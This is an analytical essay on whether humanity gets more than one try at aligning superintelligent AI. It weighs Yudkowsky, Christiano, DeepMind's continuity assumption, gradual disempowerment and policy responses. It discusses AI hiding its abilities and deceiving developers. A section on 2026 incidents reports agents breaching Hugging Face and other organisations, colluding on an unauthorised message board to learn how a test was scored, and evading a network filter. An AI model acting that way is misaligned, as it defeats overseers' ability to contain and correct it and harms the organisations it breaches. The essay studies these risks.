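The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. A method might pass hundreds of tests, but that shows only how well it works in conditions like those in the tests. A system that can't take over has no opportunity to show what it would do if it could. Developers could trick a weaker AI into believing that it could seize power, and train it not to try. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss this idea in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, but warn that a real opportunity to seize power will never be quite the same as the test.

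Yudkowsky has also compared the problem to building space probes, which nobody can repair after launch. His example in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* is the Mars Observer, an $813 million probe that went silent in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that a valve leaked fuel and oxidiser vapours during the 11-month flight, and the engine exploded when it restarted. Engineers could use what they learned on the next probe, but on Yudkowsky's premises, AI developers wouldn't get another attempt.

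### What developers can learn beforehand

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano agrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky that AI could permanently disempower humanity, perhaps in an abrupt "coup", and that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he thinks they can learn a lot before then by using small models to reproduce and study the failures they fear, increasingly with AI's help.

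Christiano also rejects the fourth premise. He expects developers to keep training as ability increases, so that each system differs only a little from the last, rather than align a weak system and then rely on the same training in a vastly stronger one. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that hides its abilities until it is sure of winning. Christiano answers that training rewards impressive results, so it would weed out models that held back. He argues that by the time an AI could design self-copying machines, earlier ones would have done something slightly less impressive, and people would have noticed.

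The two also draw opposite conclusions about deception. Yudkowsky reasons that if the ability to fake good behaviour appears about as early as the typical alignment problem of superintelligence, about half of those problems will first appear after it, when AI systems may already be deceiving their developers. Christiano replies that developers can study deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, the later problems hardly matter, and if they succeed, they can study those problems in honest systems. This is a good reply as long as developers can tell when they have succeeded, but a model that has become better at deceiving them could look the same as one that has stopped.

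Yudkowsky's main evidence for a sudden break is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and for most of history, human desires served that end well enough. Then people rapidly developed advanced technology, including contraception, and their desires stopped serving that end. Christiano finds animal breeding a better comparison because developers, like breeders, can deliberately shape what they train. He thinks that if people had bred humans to be friendly and kept checking the results, the friendliness would probably last through the present range of human behaviour but might fail far beyond it. Neither comparison is strong evidence about machines, and even Christiano's doesn't show whether friendliness would last once AI is vastly superhuman.

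### The continuity assumption

Google DeepMind's approach to safety depends on having such intermediate systems. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general ability rises fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, research effort and data. If this holds, developers can extrapolate, prepare for the abilities likely to come next, and correct their assumptions as they go. The approach covers AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, but leaves the new risks of superintelligence for later work.

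This assumption allows some jumps. A model shouldn't go from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably in one step, surprises should be rare enough for developers to deal with each one, and a jump should affect only a narrow ability. For example, a model that suddenly became excellent at writing malicious code might still be too poor at planning to carry out a complicated attack.

Shah and colleagues think larger jumps are unlikely because thousands of researchers have divided AI into many smaller problems. If progress requires solving all of them, a breakthrough on one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If progress on one can make up for a lack of progress on another, individual breakthroughs tend to average out. They also report that when developers scale models up, performance on a task almost never goes straight from chance to above 90%.

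The assumption does not limit how fast capability grows in calendar time, however. Suppose developers need six months to understand a failure and fix it. If capability doubles every four months, their models will be 2.8 times as capable by the time the fix is ready. If it doubles every month, they will be 64 times as capable, and the fix may be for a kind of system that nobody uses any more. Shah and colleagues accept that AI research done by AI could leave people very little time to react. They also expect AI to do more of the safety work, which would help only if people could trust that work.

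### Whether early failures resemble later ones

A smooth rise in ability doesn't settle whether mistakes can still be corrected. In a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Clara Collier wrote that if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast, "it follows that we'll have more than one shot at the goal". *Contra Collier on IABIED* disputes this. The objection, as a comment on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains it, is that however smoothly ability rises, people still have to apply what they learned from failures they could observe to a situation in which failure would kill them.

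Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about whether the failures of weaker AI systems resemble those of stronger ones closely enough for fixes to carry over. Someone walking out onto a frozen lake has a similar problem. The ice gets thinner gradually, but this helps the walker only if the ice creaks and cracks before it breaks.

In a discussion with Christiano on Arbital, Yudkowsky worried about whether anyone could test their disagreement before the critical stage. Simple systems might behave as Christiano expects until that stage is reached.

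This uncertainty supports caution better than it supports Yudkowsky's near-certainty of disaster. A comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED* similarly argues that without a radical discontinuity, the case for disaster may be plausible but isn't certain. Lawfare's review of the book says that Yudkowsky and Soares leave questions open, including what happens before the first superhuman system. If each generation of AI helps align the next, as *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* suggests, nobody has to align a superintelligence unaided, though the risk of failure builds up with each step.

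### Losing control without a leap

Other researchers think people could lose the ability to correct mistakes without any critical try. In his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, Christiano warns that people could lose control gradually as AI systems pursue easily measured goals. The essay also describes AI systems that seek influence and become part of so many institutions that a crisis could cause many of those systems to fail at once.

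People might lose control partly because they would understand less about the systems they use. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano points out that people who deploy AI today often have to understand it quite well, but that AI is likely to take over this work too.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends the idea to the whole of society. Economies, cultures and states have served people partly because they needed people as workers, consumers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in these roles, companies and governments have less reason to care what people want. Competition makes this replacement hard to resist, because anyone who keeps people involved falls behind.

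For example, suppose two banks employ people to check an AI's lending decisions, and each bank earns 100 a year. If one bank drops the checks, it earns 130 and its rival earns 80. The rival then drops them too, and both earn 110. Years later, the banks discover that the AI has been making bad decisions that don't show up in profits. Either bank could bring back the checks, but doing so alone would cut its earnings from 110 to 80. Most of the people who knew how to check a loan may also have retired by then. The mistake has become very hard to correct, even though no one has built a superhuman system and dropping the checks made sense to each bank at the time.

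The change isn't yet permanent, since a regulator could order both banks to restore the checks and train new staff. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define delegating decisions to AI as permanent disempowerment only when people have no realistic way to take back their influence. By that definition, people aren't permanently disempowered as long as they can replace the AI and have institutions that can change the arrangement.

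Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that people would let things go so far. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues, along with Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who describes a similar accumulation of harms, treat society as passive and include only feedback loops that make matters worse. He wants such scenarios to specify social mechanisms, meaning the recurring processes by which people interpret a technology, organise for or against it, and get locked into particular ways of using it. He also expects the outcome to vary between the United States, China and the European Union because their institutions differ.

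Jedlička's precedents for resistance to AI include the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on AI. He thinks AI could provoke stronger resistance because many of the workers it threatens are highly skilled and may be better at organising. Resistance could even come before the technology people fear. He calls this a "social singularity", in which the expectation of superintelligence causes an upheaval large enough to change whether or how anyone builds it.

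Kulveit and colleagues leave too little room for resistance, but resistance depends on the same bargaining power that they expect people to lose. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. If AI can do their jobs for less, the employer may be glad to replace them. Jedlička acknowledges that machine-breaking often had only a brief effect and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order. His mechanisms are therefore most likely to correct a mistake early, while the economy still depends on human work.

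### The incidents of 2026

Events in 2026 provide some evidence of how well correction works now. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR's August investigation found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scored.

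The response was substantial. OpenAI moved to contain the agents and published a technical report. METR and the research organisation Redwood also published reports. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Axios reported that OpenAI would also rewrite its safety rules. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. It halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

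This looks a lot like the Comet investigation. The damage was limited enough for people to find out what had happened, and the companies gave up valuable training time to fix it. It also supports Christiano's view, because secret cooperation between AI systems is one of the dangers people fear from superintelligence, and it appeared in systems that couldn't stop anyone from investigating.

But the fixes were incomplete. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. In the internal tests that led OpenAI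 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, the model had similarly failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope.

Yudkowsky's fourth premise implies that problems will return after a first fix. Ordinary experience with software gives people reason to expect the same thing, so the September escape is only weak evidence for his view. It is stronger evidence against relying on prompt preparation. Shah and colleagues recommend strengthening the closed environments that models run in before the models can escape, but OpenAI was still strengthening its environments after its agents had got out.

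Correction was also slow compared with the attack, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, and OpenAI concluded only on the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible. The week's delay did little harm, but a similar delay could be too long if agents needed only a day to do something irreversible.

The companies also decided for themselves when to stop. In February Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and under its new policy it wouldn't pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The AI safety accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September is voluntary. Embarrassing break-ins made companies act, but gradual disempowerment might never produce an incident that obvious, and the banks in the example would have no single day when they knew they had to stop.

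### Resilience, delay or a ban

If mistakes can still be corrected, resilience is the sensible policy, and it is the one Narayanan and Kapoor favour. Governments would accept that some failures will happen and focus on limiting the damage and recovering quickly. An article in Persuasion, replying to Andrea Miotti's call for a treaty banning superintelligence, similarly recommends clear standards and independent testing, as for cars and aircraft. Its argument against runaway improvement is that nearly every process eventually levels off. That is probably true, but AI could still level off far above human ability.

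A resilient policy also needs conditions for reconsidering it. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments choose triggers such as AI completing software projects of several weeks without help, or substantially automating more than half of AI research. Anthropic's figure of 26% for August isn't directly comparable with the second trigger, because it counts work that people still supervised. The slower the change, the more governments can do as it happens. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* likewise argues that people working on AI safety who expect a slow transition should spend less effort on getting every technical detail right beforehand and more on being able to influence companies and governments.

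Resilience against gradual disempowerment would mean keeping the ability to reverse it. For example, a regulator could require every bank to keep enough trained staff to run its lending without AI. Because the rule would apply to all banks, none would lose customers by following it.

Slowing development would give safety research and institutions more time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed on its own to admitting outside evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and Donald Trump promised never to "stifle" AI.

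Noah Smith objects in Noahpinion that a slowdown helps only if progress is gradual. If reaching some level of ability would set off an intelligence explosion, halving the pace of progress might only delay the explosion from 2032 to 2037. Once it began, safety research would immediately fall behind, and the AI would end up deciding its own alignment.

Smith is right that a delay doesn't remove the threshold, but five years is a long time in AI, and the value of the delay depends on what people could learn from it. If Christiano is right, they could spend those years studying systems that fail in informative ways, and reach the threshold much better prepared. If Yudkowsky is right, much of what they learned wouldn't apply beyond the threshold, and the delay would mainly be useful for arranging a permanent halt.

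Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want to prohibit superintelligence and monitor the chips that someone could use to build it. *More Was Possible*, Collier's review of their book in Asterisk, argues that these measures depend on beliefs the book barely defends, such as that the danger will come from a single AI that other systems can't monitor or counter. That is a fair criticism of the book, but the argument about the first critical try doesn't depend on there being only one AI. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a plan for several superintelligences to police one another would also have to work the first time.

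Enforcement is a harder problem for a ban. MIRI itself holds that if powerful developers refrain together, they only gain time unless both hardware and software progress stop everywhere. Smith thinks governments could arrange a slowdown if they were frightened enough, but not a complete halt. He quotes the novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1993 that the competitive advantage of better automation is so great that laws against it would only ensure someone else got it first.

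A ban could also be a mistake that nobody can fully correct. If superintelligence would have been safe, governments could lift the ban later, but that wouldn't help people who had died during the ban from diseases that superintelligence could have cured.
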